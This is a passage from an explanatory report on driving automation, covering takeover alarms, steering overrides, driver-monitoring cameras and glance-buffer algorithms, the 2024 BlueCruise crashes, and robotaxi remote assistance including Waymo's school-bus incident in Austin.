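share of requests that are real = 1 ÷ (1 + 5) = 1/6, or about 17%

Five out of six takeover requests would be false alarms. That share depends on how often the driver is really needed, as well as on the false-alarm rate. If better software cuts real needs to one every 5,000 km but false alarms continue at the same rate, only one request in 26 will be real, and the driver will have less reason to believe a warning. Engineers could reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but it would then probably miss more real dangers.

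An alarm can be correct but unnecessary, as when a pedestrian approaches the kerb, triggers a warning and then decides not to cross. Kass reports in *Unnecessary alarms* that about half of the forward-collision alarms in studies of everyday driving were of this kind. In research reviewed by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, false collision alarms made drivers respond less often and brake more slowly, but unnecessary alarms did less harm, apparently because drivers could see what had caused them. This is another argument for giving drivers a reason with a takeover request.

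*Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust* (Chen and Liu, 2025) compared false alarms with misses, in which the car gives no warning of an obstacle. Sixty people aged 20 to 30 completed six 18-minute drives in a simulator. Each drive had 15 events, and the system handled one, three or six of them incorrectly. After a miss, drivers took 0.41 seconds longer to respond at the next take-over. After a false alarm, they responded 0.14 seconds faster, but that difference could be chance. Misses also reduced trust more than false alarms did, and trust never fully recovered, even when later warnings were accurate. Lower trust evidently did not make drivers respond faster, perhaps because they paused to check whether the next warning was real.

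Older studies cited in *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) suggest the opposite, that false alarms can do more damage than misses. Differences in exposure might explain the conflict. In an 18-minute drive, Chen and Liu's participants faced an event about once a minute and had practised with both kinds of error, so they had good reason to stay alert. A commuter who has had five false alarms for every real one over several months may respond very differently, and the drive was too short to test this.

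### How control changes hands

Once drivers decide to act, they usually override the automation by pressing a pedal, turning the steering wheel or pressing a button. *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Barbin and colleagues, 2025) compared these controls in a simulator. Each of the 30 participants tried all three, with only one active on each drive. The car travelled at 110 km/h and issued takeover requests 5 seconds before the driver had to join or leave a motorway. On the last drive, it also issued one 5 seconds before reaching two crashed vehicles in its lane. A third of the participants faced this emergency with each type of control.

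| Control | Take-over time when joining a motorway | Take-over time in the emergency | Minimum time to collision in the emergency | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedals | 1.40 s | 1.04 s | 3.07 s | 0 |
| Steering wheel | 2.38 s | 2.00 s | 1.81 s | 1 |
| Button | 1.69 s | 2.49 s | 1.35 s | 3 |

At 110 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 78 metres to stop. The crash was about 153 metres away, which left roughly 2.45 seconds before full braking had to begin. Drivers with a button took 2.49 seconds on average just to press it, by which time the average driver could still change lanes but could no longer stop before the crash.

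Braking switches off the automation and slows the car in a single movement, whereas a driver who presses a button must still act to avoid the crash. The button was less of a disadvantage when nothing was urgent, and drivers joining the motorway were faster with it than with the steering wheel. The comparison is limited because there were few collisions and the participants had no phone or film to distract them. Still, it is a good reason not to make a button the only way to switch off the automation. It also means that take-over times from experiments with different controls are not directly comparable.

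Automation that accepts several kinds of override is easier to switch off by accident. Steering overrides are especially difficult to detect because the software has to distinguish a deliberate turn from a resting hand or a bump from a knee. One method is to measure torque, the twisting force on the steering column, and release control when it passes a threshold. If the threshold is 3 newton-metres and the wheel has a radius of 0.19 metres, the driver must push the rim with a force of about 16 newtons (3 ÷ 0.19), roughly what it takes to hold up a 1.6 kg bag.

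With a much lower torque threshold, a driver reaching for a drink might switch off the automated steering without noticing. With a much higher one, a frightened driver has to fight the wheel and may turn it too far when the resistance suddenly disappears. Requiring the torque to last for 0.2 seconds would filter out brief knocks but delay every real override by the same amount. The system could also lower the threshold after a take-over request, when a push on the wheel is more likely to be deliberate.

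The automation can also release the steering abruptly or gradually. An abrupt transfer makes it clear who is steering, but drivers who have only just looked up may swerve too hard. A gradual transfer can blend the two steering commands:

steering angle = *a* × driver's angle + (1 − *a*) × system's angle

In a gradual transfer, the driver's share of the steering, *a*, rises from 0 to 1, for example over 2 seconds. A startled driver might turn the wheel by 10 degrees at 30 metres per second while the system steers straight ahead. In a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase and a steering ratio of 15 to 1, this would cause a sideways acceleration of about 3.7 metres per second squared if the driver had full control, ignoring tyre slip. Half a second into the transfer, *a* is 0.25 and the same movement produces only about 0.9 metres per second squared. This protects a driver who overreacts, but it weakens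 a necessary swerve just as much. Gradual transfer is therefore better suited to a planned motorway exit than to a lorry blocking the lane.

Blending angles in this way requires electronics that can turn the front wheels independently of the steering wheel. Shared steering can also work with a conventional steering wheel, to which the driver and a motor both apply torque. The driver feels which way the system is steering and can push harder to overrule it. The motor helps to steady the car when the system is right, but it resists a swerve around an obstacle that the system has failed to detect. A driver who needs 3 newton-metres to swerve must apply 5 if the motor is pulling the other way with 2. The motor therefore has to be weak enough for any driver to overpower, or has to give way quickly when the driver resists.

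### Knowing who is driving

Mode confusion occurs when the driver is wrong about which driving tasks the car is performing. If a driver's knee switches off the automated steering and the driver doesn't notice, nobody is steering. Drivers can also think they are doing something the car is doing for them. In the experiment in *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance*, the automation intervened in most of the take-overs, apparently because the drivers had too little time to respond. Most participants still thought they had handled the take-over themselves. On a real road, this mistake could make a driver overconfident about the next take-over.

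This confusion was most common with the standard display. In the same experiment, a red colour theme shortened average reaction times by 0.42 seconds and a blue one by 0.15 seconds, although the difference between the two colours could be chance. Other displays give each mode its own colour and label. Chen and Liu's dashboard showed a grey "Manual" icon, a blue "Auto" icon and a flashing orange-red "Take over" message.

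If the automation switches off unexpectedly, the car needs to give a sound or vibration as well as show an icon, because the driver may have no reason to look at the display. The message must also show which functions are off, because a driver may override only part of the system. For example, turning the wheel might cancel the automatic steering but leave the speed control on. A display that showed only "Off" could lead the driver to expect the car to slow down on a bend when it was still holding its speed.

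If a car offers both Level 2 and Level 3 features, the driver also needs to know whether it is safe to look away. The two modes may feel identical to the driver, and an "Auto" light would not show which one is on. Even with a perfectly clear display, drivers who know they should be supervising may expect the car to act, as the Level 2 drivers who crashed on the test track did.

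## How can a car tell whether its driver is ready?

A driver who is ready to intervene is awake, can reach the controls and, at Level 2, is following the traffic closely enough to notice when the car is about to make a mistake. No sensor measures all of that, so a driver monitoring system (sensors and software that estimate whether the driver is attentive and able to act) relies on signs that usually accompany readiness. These include a hand pulling on the steering wheel and eyes pointing at the windscreen, but a driver can show both signs while thinking about something else.

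What the car must check depends on its level of automation. At Level 3, it only has to check that the driver could respond to a take-over request, for instance by confirming that their eyes are open and they are sitting upright. If a camera also detects a phone in the driver's hand, which slows the take-over, the car could make its request earlier. Level 2 is harder, because the car must estimate whether a driver who looks attentive is really following events on the road.

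### What the sensors measure

The older method uses a torque sensor in the steering, like the one that detects an override. Hands on the wheel usually twist it a little, through their weight or small corrections. In the hands-required mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, a visual warning appears if the sensor registers no twist for 15 seconds. A driver who holds the wheel lightly on a straight road may produce too little torque to register, and a weight on the rim can produce enough without any driver. Capacitive sensors detect the touch of a hand, so they can register a light grip. But neither type of sensor detects where the driver is looking.

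Ford's hands-free mode relies on a camera on top of the steering column. Software estimates the direction of the driver's head and eyes, then assigns the gaze to a zone such as the windscreen, the central screen, the instruments or the footwell. Only looking at the windscreen counts as attentive. If the driver looks elsewhere for 5 continuous seconds, the car shows a warning and sounds a chime, though the chime comes 3 seconds later if the driver is looking at the instruments. If the driver still doesn't look up, a continuous sound and a haptic signal follow, and finally the car brakes to 10 km/h or to a stop.

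According to the NTSB, the camera's estimate of gaze direction can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees. At 100 metres, an error that size is about 7 metres, or the width of two American motorway lanes. The camera can therefore show that a driver is facing the road, but not reliably whether the driver has looked at a particular stopped car. Even a driver who has looked at it may not be ready to intervene, because they may expect their own car to respond, and a camera cannot detect that expectation.

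Ford's camera system also checks only for distraction, not for drowsiness, alcohol or drugs. A separate Ford feature estimates drowsiness from irregular steering, but only while a person is steering, so it doesn't help when BlueCruise is on.

### Why attention fades

Watching for something that rarely happens is difficult even for people who are trying. In experiments published by the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1948, people watched a clock hand for two hours and tried to report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

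Supervising a machine adds the problem of over-reliance, which is using automation without properly monitoring it or in conditions it wasn't designed for. Reliable automation encourages this. The NTSB cites a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. They missed more of its failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. A driver whose car has handled the same motorway for a year has seen it work for much longer than the participants saw their system work, and the warnings in an owner's manual are weak evidence against that experience.

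Expectations also affect how much a person can take in at a glance. In one laboratory study, where half of the road scenes contained a hazard, younger people needed to watch for about 0.25 seconds to detect hazards with 80% accuracy, and older people needed about 0.45 seconds. In another, where only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, people missed 57% of the hazards. A quick look up from a phone might therefore be enough in heavy traffic, where drivers expect trouble, but not on an empty road.

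Several road studies that the NTSB cites also found that drivers did more unrelated tasks and looked away for longer with Level 2 systems than when driving manually. Part of the difference may arise because people tend to switch these systems on when driving is easy. But many owners also misjudge what the systems can do. In a 2024 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. The more comfortable owners also reported doing more things unrelated to driving.

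Even people paid to supervise an automated vehicle can stop watching the road. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with Uber's developmental automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software failed to identify her or predict her path. The test driver had been looking at a phone and looked up about one second before the car hit her. Uber had a camera facing the driver but rarely reviewed the recordings, and some months earlier it had stopped putting a second employee in each car.

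### The BlueCruise crashes

The two Ford drivers who hit stationary vehicles in early 2024 were using a system that continuously monitored their eyes. In both cases, the system classified the driver as attentive for the last 5 seconds before the crash.

The motorway in San Antonio was straight and lit, with little traffic, and the stationary Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Police found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated. He was following directions to a charging station on the central screen, and the car warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash to look at the road. In the final 5 seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he faced the road briefly, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

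Ford's timer missed this pattern because any forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds reset it to zero. None of the driver's looks at the screen was unusually long, but a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens suggests that even looks of this length are risky. When drivers had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, they took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard that appeared as they looked up, and they sometimes crashed. After looks shorter than 1.1 seconds, they took an average of 1.5 seconds and did not crash. The drivers in the experiment were steering the car themselves and were recovering from only one look away.

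In Philadelphia, the car was going through roadworks at about 27 mph over the 45 mph limit. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. She received one warning to look at the road, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last 5 seconds, the system recorded her as looking at the windscreen. But a photograph the camera took 2 seconds before impact shows her left hand holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel.

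She also had less time than the San Antonio driver. The curve of the road limited her view of the stopped cars to about 5 seconds at her speed, compared with nearly 8 at the speed limit. A car that swerved around them may also have blocked her view for part of that time.

Ford's design choices partly explain why the cars did not brake by themselves. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control does not respond to vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this to prevent sudden braking for signs and bridges. Take-over requests involve the same compromise between false alarms and missed dangers. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, acts only when the radar and camera together give the highest level of confidence. In Philadelphia, the radar and camera first registered the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero. Ford told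 the NTSB it would not expect current systems of this type to react in such conditions. An attentive driver was therefore the only real protection. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

### Testing the camera with a phone

In November 2024, investigators recreated the Philadelphia driver's position in a parked Ford to find out whether she could have been reading a phone. They matched the positions of the seat, steering column and driver's arms to the photograph, then asked a volunteer to look at several points and recorded which zone the software assigned to each.

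| Where the volunteer looked | Zone that the software assigned |
|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Lower edge of the windscreen, no phone | Windscreen |
| Just below the windscreen, no phone | Instruments |
| Phone held upright on the wheel | Windscreen |
| Phone held sideways on the wheel | Windscreen |

The software was right about every point except the phone. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot capture something the driver holds above the wheel. A driver looking at a phone there can have the same gaze angle as one looking at the road. The test involved one volunteer in one car, and he was three inches taller than the driver in the crash. The result is good evidence that she could have read a phone without getting a warning, but it does not prove that she did. Investigators could not examine her phone or interview her.

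In *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Skores (2026) reports that Ford responded by pointing out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and promised to consider the recommendations seriously. Ford had earlier told regulators that its safeguards worked as designed and that most incidents resulted from inattention or misuse, according to Jacobs in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*. This is compatible with the NTSB's findings, since the timer worked as Ford had designed it and the investigators object to the design.

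Ford also had reason to expect inattention. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential Ford research from 2018 and 2019 in which some drivers stopped watching the road or did not respond to warnings to take over. Ford says it improved the graphics and messages before launch and has found no sign of customer confusion since. It also says the system is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, but that does not show how often they do.

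The distance customers have covered does not settle the matter either. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that BlueCruise passed one billion hands-free miles in autumn 2026, but a crash rate also needs a reliable count of crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from federal investigators.

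The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitoring in new vehicles warn drivers about short glances away that add up over time, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight, and time its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. It also wants BlueCruise to require automatic emergency braking, which drivers can currently switch off, and to stop drivers from using the speed-limit function to cruise at up to 20 mph over the limit where that is unsafe. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to require similar monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. In letters on 14 April, the NTSB (2026) requested answers within 90 days, but it cannot enforce its recommendations. The crashed cars ran version 1.0 of BlueCruise and the latest is 1.4, so the monitoring in current cars may differ.

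### Adding up the glances

An algorithm that adds up short glances has existed since 2009. The Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute developed AttenD with the carmaker Saab, as a way of detecting both single long glances and repeated short ones. It keeps a buffer, a running score that starts at 2 seconds and represents how much recent information the driver has about the road:

- While the driver looks away, the buffer falls by 1 second every second.
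- When the driver looks back, nothing changes for 0.1 seconds. The buffer then rises by 1 second every second, up to the maximum of 2.
- If the buffer reaches zero, the algorithm classifies the driver as distracted.

According to NHTSA's description of AttenD, the method treats glances at the mirrors and speedometer separately because safe driving requires them. These glances reduce the buffer only after a one-second grace period.

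Suppose a driver repeatedly looks at a phone for 1.5 seconds and at the road for 0.3 seconds. The first look away reduces the buffer from 2 to 0.5. The glance at the road restores only 0.2, because its first 0.1 seconds do not count, so the driver looks down again with 0.7 left. The buffer is empty 0.7 seconds later:

1.5 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 2.5 seconds after the driver first looked away

If every forward glance resets a 5-second timer, a driver who looks away for no more than 1.5 seconds at a time could spend 50 seconds of every minute looking away without ever getting a warning.

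The table shows the same calculation for the San Antonio recording, on the assumption that the driver had a full buffer and had just looked away when the recording began.

| Seconds before impact | Driver looks at | Ford's timer at the end | AttenD buffer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 1.4 s | 0.6 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0 s | 0.9 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 1.6 s | Empty |
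| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0 s | 0.3 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 1.0 s | Empty |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0 s | 0.1 s |

The buffer would have run out 2.3 seconds before impact, when the Honda was about 77 metres ahead. At 74.7 mph, that would have been too late to stop, though perhaps not to swerve. But AttenD would already have responded to an earlier glance. Ford's system warned the driver 8 seconds before the crash, after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. A 2-second buffer would have emptied at least 3 seconds sooner, so a warning at that point would have reached him at least 11 seconds before impact, with the Honda about 370 metres away. He might not have used the extra time, since he went back to the screen after both warnings he did receive.

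AttenD can miss distraction too. A driver who alternates 1.5 seconds on a phone with 1.6 seconds on the road never empties the buffer, despite looking away almost half the time. Holding the phone in front of the windscreen would keep the buffer full if the camera made the same mistake as Ford's. The basic version also takes no account of traffic. *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (2024) classes it as using information about the driver's attention but not the road, and tests it alongside a version that warns only when the scene is also risky.

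A later version, AttenD2.0, addresses some of this by using several buffers. *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (2021) explains that the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments each have a buffer, and a driver who neglects any of them for too long counts as inattentive. The requirements change with the situation. Near a slip road, the driver has to check the sides and mirrors, while at low speed the speedometer matters less. AttenD2.0 would flag a driver who stares straight ahead and never checks a mirror, which the original algorithm would score as perfect attention. The method needs accurate gaze tracking and a model of the surroundings, and *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* presents it as initial work.

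### Do warnings change what drivers do?

Drivers usually respond to warnings immediately. After the warning in Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver's eyes on the road within 3 seconds. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, the car had twice prompted its driver to put his hands on the wheel, and both times the sensor registered them within 2 seconds. Neither driver stayed attentive for long afterwards.

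A 2025 study of everyday driving by Mueller and colleagues, which the NTSB cites, suggests that such lapses are routine. Drivers using a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 65 mph. If the warnings had taught people to keep hold of the wheel, they should have been much rarer. Neither the average nor the torque sensor shows whether drivers were forgetful or had learned to wait for the warning before touching the wheel.

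Some drivers seem to do just enough to avoid setting off the monitor. Before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla's Level 2 system was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB believes that the Philadelphia driver held her phone where she did to avoid warnings. Stricter rules would make this harder but would also produce more needless warnings, for example when a driver checks a blind spot.

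How the car drives between warnings may matter as much as the warnings. Reagan and colleagues found in 2025 that drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with a newer Level 2 system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with an older one from the same manufacturer. A 2024 study by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura describes the opposite approach, in which the system yields easily to the driver's steering and holds the lane less precisely, so that drivers can feel its imperfections and stay more involved. The NTSB considers this design approach stronger than warnings alone. However, it makes the automation less relaxing to use and works only if the driver's hands are on the wheel, so a hands-free system like the one in both Fords could not use it.

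## How do remote assistants guide a car without driving it?

A robotaxi with nobody on board has no driver to alert or monitor, so its ADS sends requests for guidance to a remote assistant, who may be in another state or on another continent. The car is often stopped or moving slowly by then, so a slow answer usually just delays it, but a wrong answer can send it into danger.

### One request from start to finish

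Suppose a robotaxi approaches roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern, an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), and the ADS cannot determine which lane they close. The ADS must detect its own uncertainty before it can request help, and no later step can make up for a failure to do so. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2025) argues that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not detect that it needed help. For example, cars from two companies have driven into freshly poured concrete.

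Companies differ in when their cars request remote assistance. A Motional car stops when it cannot confidently determine how to proceed. According to Motional's *Smart Choices*, this can happen when a sensor is blocked or when the route would break a traffic rule by crossing a lane divider. A Waymo car may request help even when it could proceed confidently, which provides a second opinion but increases the number of requests.

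The ADS then chooses a question, here which lane the cones close. Other requests range from checking whether a passenger has left the car to finding a path around an obstacle. Waymo's system matches each request with an available agent certified for that type of task. The agent can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, look at a 3D picture of what the ADS perceives, and rewind the recording to see earlier events. Rewinding helps because the agent starts with no situation awareness. A Level 3 driver who looks up from a film at least knows which road the car is on, but the agent may have been helping a car in another city a few seconds earlier.

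The ADS keeps making its own decisions while the agent looks at the scene. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo reports that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers, for instance because the traffic has moved. If the ADS still needs the answer, it checks the answer against the latest sensor data, then acts on it, delays or rejects it. In a Waymo demonstration video, the agent suggests a path, but the ADS waits because a cyclist is about to enter that path. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space and the agent proposes a way to rejoin the road. The agent then returns to the pool to wait for the next request.

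### From yes-or-no questions to suggested paths

The companies describe their tools in different amounts of detail:

| Company | What the assistant receives | What the assistant can send |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Live exterior video, a 3D view, recent recordings | An answer, a closed lane, a lane to use, a proposed path |
| Zoox | What the ADS sees and hears, and what it intends to do | An assessment of the scene, a suggested path |
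| May Mobility | Driving choices that the vehicle proposes | Approval or another suggestion |
| Motional | Exterior camera and sensor views, a proposed plan | Approval or an alternative path |
| Aurora | A request from the truck, with no tools described | Information or advice, such as about an unusual road closure |

The New York Times, quoted in NextDraft's *Me and My RC*, describes how a technician guides a Zoox car. A short message appears in a small coloured window at the side of the technician's screen. The technician then uses a mouse to draw a line around roadworks, and the car receives the line as a new route.

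These tools differ in how much they let the human decide. A yes-or-no answer gives the ADS one fact, which it uses to choose what to do. Marking a lane as closed rules out some of the ADS's options. A proposed path is close to a complete plan, although the ADS still controls steering and speed and can reject the path.

Approval can also remove a safeguard. May Mobility's assistants are allowed to approve choices that take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Waymo's cars normally avoid private driveways, but the company shows an assistant guiding one into a driveway on a blocked, narrow street so that a truck can get through. Cars would get stuck more often without such exceptions, but if an assistant misreads the scene and lifts a rule, that rule no longer protects anyone.

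Some assistants can operate parts of the vehicle directly. Assistants at Bot Auto, an automated trucking company, can switch on the hazard lights or help shut the truck down when a police officer asks, according to The Trucker's *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*. Tesla's staff can unlock doors, reboot systems and move a car a short distance. As a last resort, they can also drive it remotely at low speed.

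### Latency is the small part of the wait

Senator Markey's staff followed up the companies' letters with further questions. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* sets out the latencies they disclosed:

| Company and route | One-way latency | Type of figure | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | Typical | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Median | Not published |
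| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | Median | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Typical | Not published |
| Motional, vehicle to assistant | 300 ms | Typical | Not published |
| Motional, assistant to vehicle | 80 ms | Typical | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | None | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | None | Not disclosed |

The comparison is rough because Markey's office treats the typical figures as averages without explaining how each company calculated them, and does not specify whether the worst-case figures are one-way delays. The office argues that a half-second delay may be too long for useful guidance in a dangerous situation, partly because research suggests that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It concedes that no study or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance.

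The companies reply that an assistant does not have to prevent a collision, because the ADS does that itself. If so, what matters is how old the assistant's information is when the answer reaches the car:

age of information = latency to the assistant + time since the assistant last looked + latency back

With Motional's latencies and an assistant who takes a hypothetical 4 seconds to answer after looking at the video, the information is 0.3 + 4 + 0.08 = 4.38 seconds old. The network accounts for less than a tenth of that delay. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second would move about 22 metres in 4.38 seconds, so the ADS has to check the answer against the current scene even if the connection is excellent.

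For the same reason, the extra 100 milliseconds each way to Waymo's overseas centres matters little. The company's response time of "a matter of seconds" is an average, and Waymo has not published its slowest times, which can be much longer when many cars need help at once. An assistant who answers quickly may also have looked only hurriedly. Koopman estimates, though not from measurements, that a person might need 45 seconds or a minute to understand a scene in which several things are going wrong, and longer if the video is poor at night or they cannot tell where sounds come from.

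None of the seven companies disclosed how often its cars ask for help. May Mobility argues that companies count requests differently, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo calls its figures trade secrets and adds that the raw number reveals little about the ADS, which resolves most questions itself. That is a good reason to also publish how often a car acts on an answer. Koopman warns that if managers want the number of requests to fall, engineers may make cars less likely to ask.

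Nobody outside a company can estimate how many wrong answers its cars act on without knowing how often they act on answers and how often those answers are wrong. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the fleet drives more than four million miles a week. If its cars acted on one answer every 1,000 miles and one answer in 1,000 was wrong, they would act on about four wrong answers a week. At one answer every 100 miles and the same error rate, they would act on about 40. These rates are invented, and the real ones could be far lower or higher.

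### A wrong answer in Austin

In one publicly known case, a remote assistant gave a car the wrong answer. Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, an empty Waymo car was travelling east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. A school bus facing the other way had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals.

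According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without hitting anyone.

The car had therefore acted correctly before it sent the question. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, at least one of them between the question and the answer. If the agent saw this traffic, they might have concluded that the bus was not signalling, but the NTSB has not published what the agent saw, how long the answer took or why it was wrong.

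Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. These questions follow from the office's criticism of Waymo, the only one of the seven companies with assistants overseas. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where the company requires a local licence, not a US one. But this agent was in Michigan. The NTSB does not mention the agent's licence or the request's latency, though a delay of a fraction of a second is unlikely to explain the mistake, since the stop arms were still out when the car drove off.

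Keeping the work in the United States would not by itself have prevented this error, but there are other arguments for it. Bot Auto, which uses only US-based assistants, cites clear communication with police and familiarity with US traffic law. The newsletter Changing Lanes argues that work done across borders is harder to oversee, though it rejects the idea that remote assistance is itself a scandal.

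In the January error in Austin, the car drove on after a human gave it false information. That also distinguishes it from the software fault for which Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles a month earlier. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a new release had changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behavior. The ADS sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and updated every affected car by 17 November.

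The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. When it opened the investigation in January, it expected to need 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*, so its conclusions may come in early 2027. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. If other incidents also began with a wrong answer from a remote assistant, correcting the driving software alone may not be enough.

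### Can the car reject bad advice?

All seven companies claim that their ADS would ignore dangerous advice, though some put it more strongly than others. Waymo says that its system can reject suggestions and that, before every software release, the company tests whether the system refuses unsafe paths. Zoox says its robotaxi would not act on any guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk. The argument behind these claims is reasonable. The ADS has current data from all its sensors, while the assistant sees slightly delayed video, so the ADS is better placed to notice a cyclist entering the path.

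Markey's office points to Austin as a counterexample, and Koopman describes another, in which a remote assistant told a Waymo car in San Francisco that a red light was green. The car entered the junction, leading to an incident with a crossing vehicle that had the right of way, but nobody was seriously injured. *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* reports that Waymo blamed an assistant's incorrect prompt when one of its cars ran a red light in 2024, apparently in the same incident.

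In both cases the assistant got a fact wrong, whereas the companies' examples of rejected advice mostly concern paths. That difference may explain why the safeguard failed. The ADS can use its sensors to check whether a suggested path is clear, but if it requests help with a signal because its own evidence is inconclusive, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. This is an inference from two cases, and Waymo has not explained how its ADS weighs an assistant's answer against its own perception.

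Collision avoidance cannot fully replace the rule that drivers stop for school buses, which exists partly because a child may run out from where nobody can see them. Waymo's recall report says that the sensors and software for avoiding people remained fully functional while its cars drove past school buses, and that no collisions occurred. But a crash in Santa Monica eleven days after the Austin incident shows the limits of those systems. A nine-year-old got out of a car and ran into the road from between two vehicles, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit her, causing minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The crash did not involve wrong advice from a remote agent. An agent in Novi called 911 afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb.

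Two failures disprove the claim that an ADS always rejects dangerous advice, at least for Waymo's system. They don't show how often it fails, because the companies have not published how many answers their cars accept or reject, or how many later turn out to be wrong. Motional reports that its assistants have never contributed to a crash or near-miss.

### Who is driving?

By SAE's definitions, the agent in Michigan was not driving, because the ADS did all of the steering and braking. Koopman thinks this distinction hides who made the decision. He argues that people would normally blame whoever chose to enter a junction on a red light, so an assistant whose input causes a crash is in some sense a driver. He would count all remote assistance that affects how the vehicle moves as driving.

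Koopman's later post, *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, suggests that a Waymo car might count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds in which it asks for help, and as Level 4 again afterwards. The Level 2 label describes the agents' responsibility better than their task. Unlike Level 2 drivers, Waymo's agents see the scene only after the car has asked for help, and they have no brake. Calling them Level 2 drivers would make them responsible for a duty they don't have the equipment to perform.

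Still, some of the companies' own descriptions make the assistant sound like more than an outside adviser. Zoox's job advertisement for a *Senior/Staff Motion Planning Engineer, Teleguidance* calls remote guidance "an integral part of the self-driving stack" and refers to its input as data from a "human sensor". "Human sensor" fits what happened in Austin, where the ADS drove on after a human gave it incorrect information. A letter from NHTSA about Zoox's exemption from federal vehicle rules also describes the assistants as monitoring the operation to ensure safety. Zoox told Markey, however, that the assistants monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car requests help.

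Waymo has gone further in two ways. It has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get out of a fast lane, though the company says it has never used the tool outside training. After a 2026 recall over motorway construction zones, the remedy Waymo described to NHTSA (2026) also included more remote assistance for cars that enter such zones. Most of the changes were to the software, but by including remote assistance in a safety remedy, Waymo is relying on it for safety.

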